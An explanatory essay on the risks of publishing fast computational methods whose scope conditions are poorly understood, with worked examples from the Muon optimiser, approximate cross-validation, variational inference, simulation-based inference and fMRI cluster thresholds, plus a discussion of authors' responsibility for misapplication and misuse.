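# Releasing fast computational methods that are poorly understood: misapplication, misuse and what their authors owe

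## What is the risk in releasing a fast method that is not well understood?

A general-purpose method is an algorithm or statistical procedure that is not tied to one application. Examples include linear regression; optimisers, which adjust a model's internal numbers (its parameters) during training; and approximate inference schemes, which estimate probabilities that would take too long to calculate exactly. An acceleration technique is a method whose main contribution is to speed up an existing computation or reduce the resources it needs. Researchers publish many of these, often with free code, and a successful one can spread through a field before anyone knows exactly when it fails. People may then use it in good faith where it does not work, or use it to do harm with less time and computing power than they needed before.

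### Why speed is the selling point

A method that halves the computation a task needs lets the same team use more data, fit a larger model, serve more users, or do the old job with less electricity. Authors therefore advertise efficiency. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) found that 73% of a sample of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers appealed to efficiency, while 63% appealed to novelty. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, used word-list classifiers to track ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, and found that efficiency tended to appear together with novelty. Abstracts show what authors think will make a paper appealing, which may differ from why they wrote it.

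A current example is Muon, an optimiser for neural networks that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Most of a network's parameters sit in matrices, and at each training step the optimiser receives a matrix $G$ that points towards lower error. Any such matrix factors as $G = USV^\top$, where $S$ holds the singular values, the strengths of the update in its different directions. Muon discards $S$ and steps along $UV^\top$, so that every direction counts equally. Computing the factors exactly at every step would cost too much. Muon therefore rescales the matrix and repeats a cheap operation a few times, in its simplest form

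$$X \leftarrow (1+\beta)X - \beta XX^\top X,$$

which pushes the singular values towards 1 using nothing but matrix multiplication. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) puts the gain at roughly a factor of two in training efficiency over AdamW, the usual choice for language models. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, describe it as one of the new defaults and name DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, among the systems trained with it.

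### What "poorly understood" can mean

A method can be poorly understood in at least three ways. In the simplest, nobody has a theory of when it works. People were adopting Muon without such a theory, and in January 2026 *Preconditioning Benefits* still called its theoretical foundation "far from complete". In June, *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) found that it was still unclear when Muon beats older optimisers, and warned that practitioners could commit large sums to the wrong one. In that paper's own runs with a constant step size, Muon cut the error fast for 500 steps and then stalled at a fairly high level, so a short trial would have made it look better than it was. Part of the problem was that theorists had been studying an idealised algorithm. Muon owes its speed to the approximate operation above, which *Understanding Practical Optimization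 in Machine Learning* (2026) identifies as the piece missing from earlier theory.

A partial answer came in November, two years after Muon itself. Optimisers estimate $G$ from small random batches of data, so their estimates are noisy. In *When and Why Muon Wins*, Tao, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the shape of that noise with one number, $\chi$, which equals 1 when the noise spreads evenly over all directions and rises to $m$, the smaller dimension of the matrix, when a few directions dominate. They proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needs more steps than Muon by a factor that grows with $\chi$, from order $m$ to order $m^2$. In their experiments, the noise in language models was strongly concentrated, and Muon reduced the final loss of a model with 1.34 billion parameters from 6.22 to 3.22. In a small image network, the noise was nearly even and Muon's advantage disappeared.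 The theorem matches these experiments only loosely, because it is a worst-case result and gives Muon an advantage of order $m$ even when the noise is spread evenly. Still, the work is a first sketch of Muon's *scope conditions*, the assumptions about data, model and setting under which researchers know a method to give acceptable answers.

In other cases a theory exists, but users cannot readily check its assumptions. Gradient boosting, which many people know through the software package XGBoost, predicts by adding up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. It is among the most widely used methods for data in tables. Yet most ways of measuring the uncertainty of its predictions lack formal guarantees, as Fang, Tan and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression*, point out. Their own guarantees need two assumptions. The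 structure of each tree must be independent of the outcomes in the data, and after some point in training the structures must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. A careful user can force both to hold by changing the procedure, for instance by refitting the trees' values on separate data. Of the second, the authors remark that it may also come about naturally, which is little help to someone looking at an ordinary run and wondering whether it has. (Their experiments went well without the adjustments.)

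*Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025), a theory paper on estimating a distribution partly from people's comparisons, states more openly than most that its assumptions are "challenging to verify", even for someone who has the model's exact formula. It suggests using a computer proof checker, or drawing random samples and looking for violations, but rarer violations take more samples to find.

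In other cases the theory exists but users do not know it. Image networks rely on convolutions, small filters that slide across a picture. Software stores these filters as four-dimensional arrays, but Muon's mathematics concerns matrices, so standard Muon code first flattens each array into a matrix. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (Boissin, Massena and colleagues, 2026) shows that flattening loses information, because a 3×3 filter with 8 input channels then looks the same as a 1×1 filter with 72, though the two do very different things to an image. Other researchers showed in 2019 and 2020, before Muon existed, that orthogonalising the flattened filter (setting its singular values to 1) does not orthogonalise the convolution itself. People who train image networks with the standard code rely on this shortcut, whether or not they know about it.

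The shortcut did no damage in this case. Boissin and colleagues built a version that respects the geometry of convolutions, and it did no better. After a single pass through ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, both versions classified more than 52% of images correctly, against 30.47% for SGD. Using a method outside its scope conditions therefore doesn't guarantee failure, but it removes the reason to expect success. Tao and colleagues, however, found that Muon's advantage on image networks vanished. The most likely explanation for the difference is the length of training, because Boissin and colleagues found that the network's own capacity becomes the limit as runs get longer. Someone who had read only one of the two papers could easily come away with the wrong advice.

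### Honest mistakes and hostile uses

*Misapplication* is the honest use of a method outside its scope conditions. It is most dangerous when it ends in a *silent failure*, a wrong answer with no visible sign of error. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a network to carry four numbers from seven input formats to seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. With SGD, the network learned the structure that all the pairings share and handled the unseen ones. With a simplified form of Muon, it memorised the 14 and did badly on the rest. Both versions fitted their training data perfectly, so the problem showed up in a test on the unseen pairings and not in the training curve. Such a test is a *diagnostic*, a check run with or after a method that signals when its answer should not be trusted. This was a toy task, and in another of their experiments the ranking of the two optimisers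 reversed when they changed one property of the images, so it would be wrong to conclude that Muon generalises badly everywhere.

*Malicious use* is the deliberate use of a method to cause harm. In such cases the method may work as intended. *Misuse* covers both misapplication and malicious use.

Misapplication and misuse call for different remedies. Suppose a planner at a supermarket chain forecasts tomorrow's bread sales with gradient boosting and treats the range around each forecast as a guarantee. If the documentation warns that the ranges are too narrow for newly opened shops, the planner has good reason to heed it, because wrong forecasts mean empty shelves or stale bread. Now suppose a swindler trains a model to imitate voices on the telephone, and a new optimiser halves the cost of training. A warning about the optimiser's weaknesses won't stop the swindler, and may help the swindler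 avoid a few wasted training runs.

Measures against the swindler have to work without the swindler's cooperation, such as better defences for the people targeted, or limits on who gets the method and when. One such limit is *staged release*, in which authors publish in steps and delay or restrict the riskier parts. Biology and computer security have their own norms for this. Staged release also keeps the method from the supermarket for a while. Whether that delay achieves anything depends on the *counterfactual effect* of publication, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If three other groups are about to post the same speed-up, holding one paper back has little effect.

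People often call a method *dual-use* when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, but definitions vary. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for computational linguistics conferences, also includes benefits and harms that can arise when people use a technology as intended. In the common sense, nearly every general-purpose method is dual-use, so the label alone is little help in judging the risk of releasing one.

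### The three kinds of harm in the NeurIPS checklist

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, requires a checklist with every paper, in which it asks authors to consider three kinds of harm. The first arises when people use a technology as intended and it works correctly. For example, a faster image-matching routine could let a city search all its camera footage in real time, even if residents object to being searched. The second arises when people use the technology as intended but it gives incorrect results, as when a fast approximation inside a medical model returns the wrong risk for a patient the model was meant to cover. The third comes from misuse, which NeurIPS describes as "intentional or unintentional", so it includes both a swindler who 
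uses a method to defraud people and a planner who misapplies one by mistake.

These categories work for a well-understood product. A poorly understood method blurs the line between the second and the third, because nobody can say whether a use was proper until somebody has established where the method applies. For example, it is unclear whether using Muon on convolutions was intended use, since the standard code supports it but the theory does not. If the results had been bad, users could have blamed the software, and its authors could have replied that the mathematics didn't support that use.

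### How the question reached computing

For most of the field's history, authors wrote only about benefits. Of the 100 papers examined in *Automating Ambiguity*, one discussed possible negative effects, one mentioned that there might be some, and 98 mentioned none. In *It's Time to Do Something* (2021), first published as a blog post in March 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues attacked the underlying assumption that computing research does more good than harm. They compared the field to a medical profession that wrote about the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects. They proposed that peer reviewers require papers and grant proposals to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", with evidence for both.

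Hecht and colleagues proposed something milder than their tone suggested. They would still have allowed publication of papers likely to do net harm, but they wanted funders to be hard on proposals for such work and the profession to judge researchers who kept choosing it. As a first test of what counts as reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had already drawn significant media coverage.

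*Confronting demons of the computer age* (Axios, 2018) reported opposing views on researchers' responsibility for harmful uses of their work. One online commenter objected that "Engineers are not philosophers". Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student working on software that follows people from camera to camera, said of bad actors: "We cannot control them." Joseph Redmon, another doctoral student, took the other side. At a conference, a member of the military had told Redmon how exciting it would be to run Redmon's computer-vision algorithm on drone footage. Redmon's next paper on the algorithm included a note about researchers' duty to consider harm.

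Hecht and colleagues anticipated the objection that nobody can foresee all the uses of a technology. They replied that authors already make such forecasts when they promise benefits, and that many harms are easy to predict, such as the effect of self-driving vehicles on drivers' jobs, which was obvious years ahead. The first argument is strong, since authors who claim to foresee benefits can hardly say that harms are unforeseeable. The second is persuasive because of the example chosen, a technology whose use was obvious.

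In 2020 NeurIPS began to ask for an *impact statement*, the passage of a paper in which authors discuss its possible effects on society, good and bad. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, quote the organisers' reason: researchers should think about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as benefits. (Under its current rules NeurIPS (2026) requires no separate section, though authors must still consider negative impacts, and its checklist spares generic optimisers part of the task.)

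### A method with no application of its own

Hecht's comparison with side effects fits an optimiser less well because, unlike a drug, an optimiser doesn't come with a condition to treat or a dose. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) says in its ethics guidelines that most papers offer general-purpose methods, such as optimisation algorithms, whereas ethical concerns show up in deployed applications, such as surveillance systems. Impact also tends to build up over many papers, which makes it hard to assign a share of it to any one. Prunkl and colleagues add that a single machine-learning technique may suit a broad range of applications, and that even social scientists and ethicists who specialise in forecasting impacts find it hard.

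Hecht and colleagues argued that cheap storage and fast graphics processors had encouraged companies to collect every possible data point about their users and keep it indefinitely, so researchers in those areas should discuss the risk to privacy. This is persuasive as a description of the whole trend, but it gives much less guidance to a researcher whose paper makes one operation 20% faster, because nobody could measure that paper's contribution to the trend. The media-coverage test would seldom flag the paper either, because journalists write about the surveillance system and not about the routine inside it.

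Misapplication is easier for a method's author to anticipate than hostile use. Whether a method fails depends on the data, the model and the setting. At release, the author usually knows more about these than anyone else, including which assumptions the proof needed, which datasets the experiments covered and what happened in the runs that went wrong. The author can write this down without predicting who will use the method or for what. Hostile use depends on other people's aims and budgets, which the author knows no more about than anyone else.

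## How can a fast approximation give wrong answers without warning?

An approximation can fail without stopping the program or printing an error because it replaces the user's problem with an easier one. The software may solve the easier problem perfectly and report success, even though the result is far from the answer the user wanted. Approximate cross-validation is a good example to examine because in simple cases anyone can work out the right answer and compare it with the approximation.

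### Exact and approximate cross-validation

*Cross-validation* estimates how well a model will predict data it has not seen. An analyst holds back part of the data (a *fold*), fits the model to the rest and measures its error on the fold. The analyst repeats this for every fold and averages the errors. In the leave-one-out version, each fold is a single observation, so with 10,000 observations and a model that takes a minute to fit, the computation takes about a week.

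Ghosh, Stephenson and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Cross-Validation for Structured Models*, developed a shortcut for data linked in time or space, such as traffic counts or crime by neighbourhood. It rests on the *infinitesimal jackknife*, a statistical idea from the 1970s. In the simplest case, with independent observations, each observation $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, and the fitted parameters minimise a weighted sum:

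$$\hat\theta(w)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i f_i(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta).$$

Here $f_i$ is the model's error on observation $i$, and $\lambda R$ is a penalty that keeps the parameters reasonable. With every weight at 1 this is the ordinary fit, and setting $w_i$ to 0 drops observation $i$. Exact cross-validation solves the problem again with $w_i=0$. The shortcut works out how the fit begins to move as $w_i$ falls slightly below 1, and then extends that movement in a straight line all the way to 0. In mathematical terms it is a first-order Taylor step:

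$$\hat\theta_{-i}\approx\hat\theta+H^{-1}g_i.$$

The vector $g_i$ is the gradient of $f_i$ at the fitted parameters. The matrix $H$ is the *Hessian*, which contains the second derivatives of the whole objective and measures how steeply the total error rises as the parameters move away from the best fit. The analyst fits the model once, inverts $H$ once and uses the inverse for every fold.

The saving is large. Exact cross-validation costs one pass through the data, times the number of steps the optimiser takes, times the number of folds. With 100 steps and 1,000 folds, that makes 100,000 passes. The approximation costs the equivalent of a few passes, plus one matrix inversion and some multiplication for each fold. (The inversion grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so ten times the parameters make it a thousand times slower.)

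Ghosh and colleagues list three conditions for using the method. The analyst must have fitted the model by optimisation. The objective must have second derivatives, and $H$ must be invertible at the fitted parameters. The fits for all the folds must minimise the same weighted objective, with only the weights changing between folds. These conditions ensure that a computer can evaluate the formula, but not that the straight line stays close to the curve it replaces.

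The paper's main theorem leaves that question open too. Optimisers often stop a little short of the best fit, and Ghosh and colleagues proved that the approximation gets worse only gradually as they stop further away. Their bound on the total error has one term for stopping short and another, of unknown size, for the error of the straight-line step itself. They expected the second term to be small because earlier work had found it small in various models, but measuring it would require an exact cross-validation.

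Ghosh and colleagues tested their approximations on 25 weeks of traffic counts from a freeway near a baseball stadium in Los Angeles, sentences from a standard language data set, and crime figures for 384 census tracts in Philadelphia. The approximate errors were close to the exact ones in every fold they compared. This is good evidence for models like these, but all three had few parameters for the amount of data. The traffic model, for instance, had 11 parameters and 50,400 observations. Ghosh and colleagues cautioned that the approximations might "fail without warning" in other cases.

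### Why the error is largest for the most influential points

Least-squares regression allows an exact comparison. Let $x_i$ hold the inputs of observation $i$, let $r_i$ be the fitted value minus the actual one, and let $A=X^\top X$, where $X$ is the table of all the inputs. The approximate shift in the coefficients from dropping the observation is $A^{-1}x_ir_i$. An exact refit uses the matrix without that observation, $A-x_ix_i^\top$. A standard identity for inverting such a matrix gives

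$$\text{exact shift}=(A-x_ix_i^\top)^{-1}x_ir_i=\frac{A^{-1}x_ir_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i.$$

$h_i$ is the observation's *leverage*. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the observation's inputs are unlike those of the other observations, so that the fit depends heavily on that one point. The approximate shift equals the exact shift times $(1-h_i)$. The method recovers 99% of the shift at a leverage of 0.01, but only 10% at 0.9.

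Suppose a warehouse wants to estimate how many hours it takes to unload a delivery van. On each of nine days, one van came and unloading took two hours. On the tenth day, nine vans came, but somebody forgot to log the hours, so the database holds a zero. An analyst fits a line through the origin. The squared van counts add up to $9\times1^2+9^2=90$, so the tenth day has a leverage of $81/90=0.9$ and each of the others has $1/90$, or about 0.01. The fitted slope is 0.2 hours per van, but the true value is 2.

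| | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Slope after dropping an ordinary day | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Slope after dropping the tenth day | 2.00 | 0.38 |
| Cross-validated mean squared error | 35.4 | 4.2 |

With exact cross-validation, the analyst would notice the problem, because the error estimate is enormous and nearly all of it comes from one day. The approximate estimate is more than eight times too small and looks unremarkable. The bad day wouldn't stand out in the ordinary residuals either, because the line misses all ten days by exactly 1.8 hours.

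The problem is worse when the leverage is exactly 1, which happens when, for example, a model has a separate term for each shop and one shop has a single day of data. An exact refit without that day is impossible because no data remain to estimate the shop's term, and the software typically reports a singular matrix. The approximation still runs without warning. The full model fits that day perfectly, so $r_i=0$, the estimated shift is zero, and the day counts as a perfect prediction.

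The approximation is unnecessary for least squares, because a single fit already gives every exact leave-one-out coefficient, as the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows. But the same first-order estimate, called the *influence function*, is popular for finding the training examples that most affect a machine-learning model. Many researchers had considered it accurate for linear models at least. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved that even in linear models it can fail to find the single most influential point, because it understates the effect of high-leverage points more than that of others. They add that the estimates can correlate well with the true effects overall and still be misleading about extreme points. A high correlation on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the method will find outliers.

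The problem extends to other models. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trained classifiers by logistic regression on images, text and sound, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, and compared the predicted effects with those of actually refitting the model. The standard estimate was usually too small. It was less accurate when the number of examples was closer to the number of parameters, and more accurate under a strong penalty. In another test, they added a picture of a car labelled "truck" to the training data, and the standard estimate understated the damage it did. Someone who uses this estimate to screen data for sabotage could miss such a picture.

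Rubinstein and Hopkins also found that they could correct the error by dividing each estimate by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is a version of leverage suited to the model. The corrected predictions were close to the truth, and the extra running time was negligible. The correction amounts to a full *Newton step* for each point, which uses the Hessian without that point. Ghosh and colleagues had rejected Newton steps because in complex models every fold needs a new matrix inversion. The steps hardly improved accuracy in their tests, so the decision was reasonable on that evidence.

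The correction works better for single points than for groups. Hu and colleagues showed that when a least-squares data set contains $c$ identical copies of an observation, each with leverage $h$, removing all of them moves the prediction $c(1-h)/(1-ch)$ times as far as removing one. For two copies with a leverage of 0.45 each, the factor is 11, but adding up the corrected single effects gives a factor of 2. The sum is too small because the fit barely changes while one copy remains.

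The estimate can even get the sign of an effect wrong. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes an earlier analysis of real data in which the approximation predicted a positive effect after some observations were removed, but refitting the model without them gave a negative one. A limit on the parameter values may have caused the error.

Breaking a condition does not always do harm, as with Muon and convolutions. The LASSO, a popular penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, has a sharp corner at zero and so no second derivative there. In 2018 researchers proposed assuming that dropping an observation leaves the same coefficients at zero, and applying the shortcut to the other coefficients. The assumption is generally not quite true, yet the results were accurate, and for years nobody could fully explain why. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Accuracy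 of Approximate Leave-One-Out*, proved in October that the expected gap between the exact and approximate error estimates shrinks at least as fast as $\log^{3/2}(en)/\sqrt n$ for $n$ observations, even when the number of parameters grows in step with $n$.

Exact cross-validation itself converges to the true error at that rate, apart from the logarithm, so the shortcut loses little. The earlier bound shrank like $n^{-1/24}$, so halving it took about 17 million times as much data, and in practice it guaranteed nothing. People who used the shortcut before this proof turned out to be right on average. But the theorem concerns the average over all observations, so the error on one of them could still be large, and it assumes that the observations are independent draws from a single distribution.

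### Intervals that are too narrow

Other approximations get the central estimate right and the uncertainty wrong. Bayesian statistics describes what the data reveal about unknown quantities with a probability distribution, the *posterior*, which can rarely be calculated exactly. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples whose distribution approaches the posterior if it runs long enough. *Variational inference* instead searches a family of simple distributions for the member closest to the posterior. *Quantized Variational Inference* (Dib, 2020) describes it as generally needing less computation than sampling but often crude.

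The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For data $y$, unknowns $z$ and a candidate distribution $q$,

$$\log p(y)=\mathrm{ELBO}(q)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z\mid y)\big).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so the software can minimize the divergence by maximizing the first term on the right, the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO).

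The simplest family, *mean-field*, treats the unknowns as independent. Suppose the true posterior for two unknowns is Gaussian, with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best independent approximation is also Gaussian with means of 0, so only its variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ remain to be found. Write $\Lambda$ for the inverse of the true covariance matrix. Because the approximation has no correlation, the off-diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ drop out, and

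$$\mathrm{KL}=\text{constant}-\tfrac12\log s_1^2-\tfrac12\log s_2^2+\tfrac12\left(\Lambda_{11}s_1^2+\Lambda_{22}s_2^2\right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s_1^2$ to zero gives $s_1^2=1/\Lambda_{11}$. The inverse matrix is

$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{1-0.9^2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so $s_1^2=1-0.81=0.19$, less than a fifth of the true variance. This is the uncertainty that would remain about the first unknown if somebody had already revealed the second.

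A 95% interval from the approximation extends $1.96\times\sqrt{0.19}\approx0.85$ on either side of zero. The true distribution is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, so the interval contains the true value only about 61% of the time. At a correlation of 0.99, it would contain the true value only about 22% of the time.

The approximation can overstate or understate the uncertainty, depending on which quantity the user is interested in. It gives a variance of 0.38 for both the difference between the two unknowns and their sum. The true variance of the difference is 0.2, so the approximation is too cautious there, but the true variance of the sum is 3.8, ten times larger than the approximation gives.

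The user sees no sign of any of this during the run. The ELBO climbs and levels off, as it should. At its peak it lies about 0.83 below $\log p(y)$, and that gap is the KL divergence. But the user can't tell how large the gap is, because $\log p(y)$ is the quantity nobody could calculate. Convergence shows that the software has found the best member of the family, but even the best member may be a poor approximation.

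### Overconfidence in simulation-based inference

A newer class of methods, based on neural networks, has the same weakness. Many sciences use simulators that turn parameters into data, for example infection and recovery rates into an epidemic curve. Researchers usually need to go the other way, from an observed curve to the rates that could plausibly have produced it. Ordinary MCMC requires a formula for the probability of the data given the parameters, but for many simulators nobody can write one down. *Simulation-based inference* avoids the need for this formula by running the simulator many times. In its most direct neural form, *neural posterior estimation*, a network learns from simulated pairs of parameters and data to turn new data into an approximate posterior.

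*Amortised* networks are attractive because they are fast. After a single round of training, a network can process any number of new observations. *Consistency Models for Scalable and Fast Simulation-Based Inference* (Schmitt, Pratz and colleagues, 2023) mentions an application with more than a million data sets, and presents its own method as a way to draw samples even faster. *Sequential* methods concentrate on one observation. They run some simulations, form a rough posterior, and use it to decide where to simulate next.

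In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) asked whether users could rely on the resulting posteriors. They tested the main neural methods, amortised and sequential, along with older methods that keep the simulations most similar to the data. They used seven benchmarks, ranging from a toy problem to colliding black holes, with budgets of about 1,000 to 131,000 simulations. To measure *coverage*, they drew a parameter value at random, simulated data from it, computed a region that should contain the true value with, say, 95% probability, and checked whether it did. They repeated this on at least 5,000 simulated observations for each amortised network and 300 for each sequential method. A method is overconfident if its regions contain the true value less often than the stated probability.

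Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one benchmark. The problem was worse with small simulation budgets, especially for the sequential methods, which are designed to need fewer simulations. Hermans and colleagues suggest a likely reason is that when an early round wrongly rules out some parameter values, later rounds stop simulating them, which reinforces the mistake. Large budgets did not guarantee that overconfidence would disappear. Averaging five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, though sometimes not enough to remove the overconfidence.

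Hermans and colleagues argued that scientists should prefer regions that are too wide to regions that are too narrow. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, explains that a region that is too narrow may lead researchers to reject a correct theory and follow a wrong one, while one that is too wide only delays the rejection of a wrong theory. This is convincing for fundamental physics but less so where delay does harm, as in an epidemic, when a very wide range of infection rates gives health officials little to act on. Hermans and colleagues also note that a method can pass the coverage test by ignoring the data and returning the researcher's initial beliefs, so researchers must also measure how much the method learned.

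Calibration has improved since then, but unevenly. Delaunoy describes two remedies. One adds a term to training that discourages overconfidence. The other uses networks that represent uncertainty about their own parameters, which helps when simulations are scarce. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) reported coverage close to the stated level on most of its benchmark tasks, using 30,000 simulations per task. The method was clearly overconfident on one task, where the data included 92 columns of irrelevant noise.

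### When the simulator is wrong

Hermans and colleagues assumed that the simulator was a perfect copy of reality. Most newer work drops that assumption. A network trained on an inaccurate simulator may give badly wrong answers for real data, and the usual coverage test cannot detect this because the test data come from the same simulator as the training data. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) states that passing the test certifies its own network only for data from the simulator, not for cases where the simulator may be wrong.

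O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, used four tasks with known true parameters to score the gap between actual and stated coverage, averaged over all confidence levels. A score of zero is ideal, a negative score means overconfidence, and the worst possible score is about −0.5. Their method uses unlabelled real observations to learn how reality differs from the simulator.

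| Task | Mismatch between simulator and data | Standard network | With a learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour growth | Cells are missing from the tumour's core | −0.44 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic | 5% of weekend infections appear on Monday | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum | Measurement noise is 20% instead of 5% | −0.45 | 0.19 |
| Starlight | The stars come from an unusual population | −0.29 | 0.01 |

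The epidemic result is the most worrying because the mismatch is so ordinary. With a small delay in weekend reporting, the standard network's regions hardly ever contained the true rates. In the pendulum task, the standard network gave estimates closer to the true values and predictions closer to the observed data than the repaired network did. Only its uncertainty was wrong, so a user who judged the two by predictive fit would have chosen the overconfident network.

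The repair has limits. O'Callaghan and colleagues used 10,000 real observations, and coverage was poor with very small data sets. They also had to choose the general form of the mismatch in advance, and the repair may not correct a mismatch of another form. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) takes a more direct approach, correcting the posterior with real measurements whose true parameters are known. O'Callaghan and colleagues object that such measurements often don't exist.

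A wrong model also harms slow methods such as MCMC. But according to *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026), MCMC's wrong answer is still interpretable, because it settles on the parameter values that bring the model as close to reality as possible. A neural estimate can't be interpreted this way, because the network was never trained on data like those it now receives. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) tested a neural method on real radio measurements, using a simulator known to be imperfect. Adding a slower sampling stage after the network markedly improved the predictions.

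### The price of checking

In each of these cases, the error is the difference between the fast answer and a slow one that the user chose not to compute. For approximate cross-validation, getting the slow answer means refitting the model for every fold. This was too slow even for Ghosh and colleagues' timing comparison on the traffic data, so they ran exact cross-validation on 10 folds and multiplied the time by 100. For variational inference, the obvious check is a long MCMC run.

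A spot check takes less computation, but it tends to miss rare failures. If one observation in 1,000 has dangerously high leverage, exact refits for ten observations chosen at random have a 1% chance of including it. Choosing the observations by leverage works better and takes little computation in simple models, but the user must already know what kind of failure to look for.

In simulation-based inference, a coverage test can detect one kind of error. The test takes little computation for an amortised network, which needs no retraining, but a sequential method has to start again for every test observation. In the study by Hermans and colleagues, the evaluation took about 200 days of processor time for an amortised method and 2,800 for a non-amortised one. *RECAP* (2026) notes a similar computational burden for methods that guarantee coverage at every parameter value, if they repeat the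 calibration for each candidate value. Recent methods use one set of simulations for all the candidates, but their guarantees then depend on how accurately they estimate intermediate quantities.

The quick coverage test also can't show whether the simulator is accurate. Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, recommends drawing parameters from the network's posterior, running the simulator on them and comparing the results with the real observation, but warns that this takes a lot of computation. Thiele adds that more accurate simulators tend to be slower. A team short of computing time may therefore switch to a cruder simulator and generate more training data with it. The network's coverage score may well improve even as its answers about the real world get worse. To detect this, the team would have to run the slower, more accurate simulator.

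## Does making a method easier to use lead to more misapplication?

The harm that silent failures do across a whole field depends on how many people use the method and what they do with the answers. A rough estimate multiplies four factors:

$$\text{harm}=\text{uses}\times\text{share outside the scope conditions}\times\text{share of those errors undetected}\times\text{harm per error}.$$

This counts every use outside the scope conditions as an error, which overstates the harm a little because some of these uses work well, as Muon did on convolutions.

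A simpler interface can raise the first two factors at once. It brings in more users, and the new users may know less about the method's assumptions than the earlier specialists. Suppose specialists run a method 1,000 times a year with their own code, and then someone makes a web page where anyone can run it by clicking a button.

| Invented figures | Own code | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 1,000 | 3,000 |
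| Share outside the scope conditions | 20% | 40% |
| Share of errors undetected | 90% | 90% |
| Hidden errors | 180 | 1,080 |
| Sound uses | 800 | 1,800 |

Uses tripled and the share outside the scope conditions doubled, so hidden errors rose sixfold. Sound uses also more than doubled, which is a benefit. But anyone who relies on these results is now worse off, because 38% of the results that nobody has caught as wrong are in fact wrong, up from 18%. To keep hidden errors at 180 with three times the uses, the share outside the scope conditions would have to fall below 7%.

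It is fairly easy to estimate how often a method is used by counting papers, but much harder to estimate what share of those uses fall outside its scope conditions, because someone has to check each paper. None of the studies below measured the same users' error rate before and after a tool became simpler, so the most useful evidence comes from comparisons of different tools used under similar pressure to publish.

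### Default settings in brain imaging

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks activity in thousands of small blocks of the brain, called voxels. Testing every voxel separately produces many false alarms, so most researchers use *cluster inference*. The software first keeps the voxels whose p-values fall below a cut-off, usually 0.01 or 0.001. It then checks whether any group of neighbouring voxels among these is larger than chance would produce. Two of the main packages, SPM and FSL, make this second check with a formula that assumes the signal is equally smooth all over the brain and the correlation between two points falls with distance along a bell curve.

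Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested the packages on scans of 396 healthy people at rest. They drew random groups from these people and analysed the scans as if they had been performing a task, so any "activity" in a group, or difference between two groups, was a false alarm. They ran nearly two million such analyses with SPM, FSL and a third package, AFNI. A false alarm should have occurred in 5% of them, but with a cut-off of 0.01 the rate was as high as 60%. A cut-off of 0.001 gave much better results. The likely cause was that correlations in real scans extend much further than the packages' bell-curve model implied. The final version of the paper, *Cluster failure* (2016), reached the same conclusion with three million analyses.

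The packages had different default cut-offs, which allows a rough test of how much convenience matters. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) examined 388 papers from 2017, 270 of which used cluster inference.

| Package | Default cut-off | Studies using 0.001 or stricter |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.001 | 70.9% |
| AFNI | none | 37.6% |
| FSL | 0.01 | 23.1% |

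One would expect this order if many users accept whatever the software offers. Publication pressure can't easily explain the gap, because users of all three packages were competing for space in the same journals. Laboratories choose their own software, so some of the gap may reflect local habits. Still, the comparison suggests that a convenient tool can reduce or increase misapplication, depending on its default. Many researchers had probably finished their analyses before *Cluster failure* came out in mid-2016, so the survey provides little evidence of whether they would have heeded it.

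Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that the failure at lax cut-offs was "well known" and followed from the theory. If so, most FSL users either did not know this or preferred a setting that gives more results. Yeung noticed a few studies with unusual cut-offs, such as 0.0125, which could give the impression that the researchers had adjusted them until the clusters they wanted appeared.

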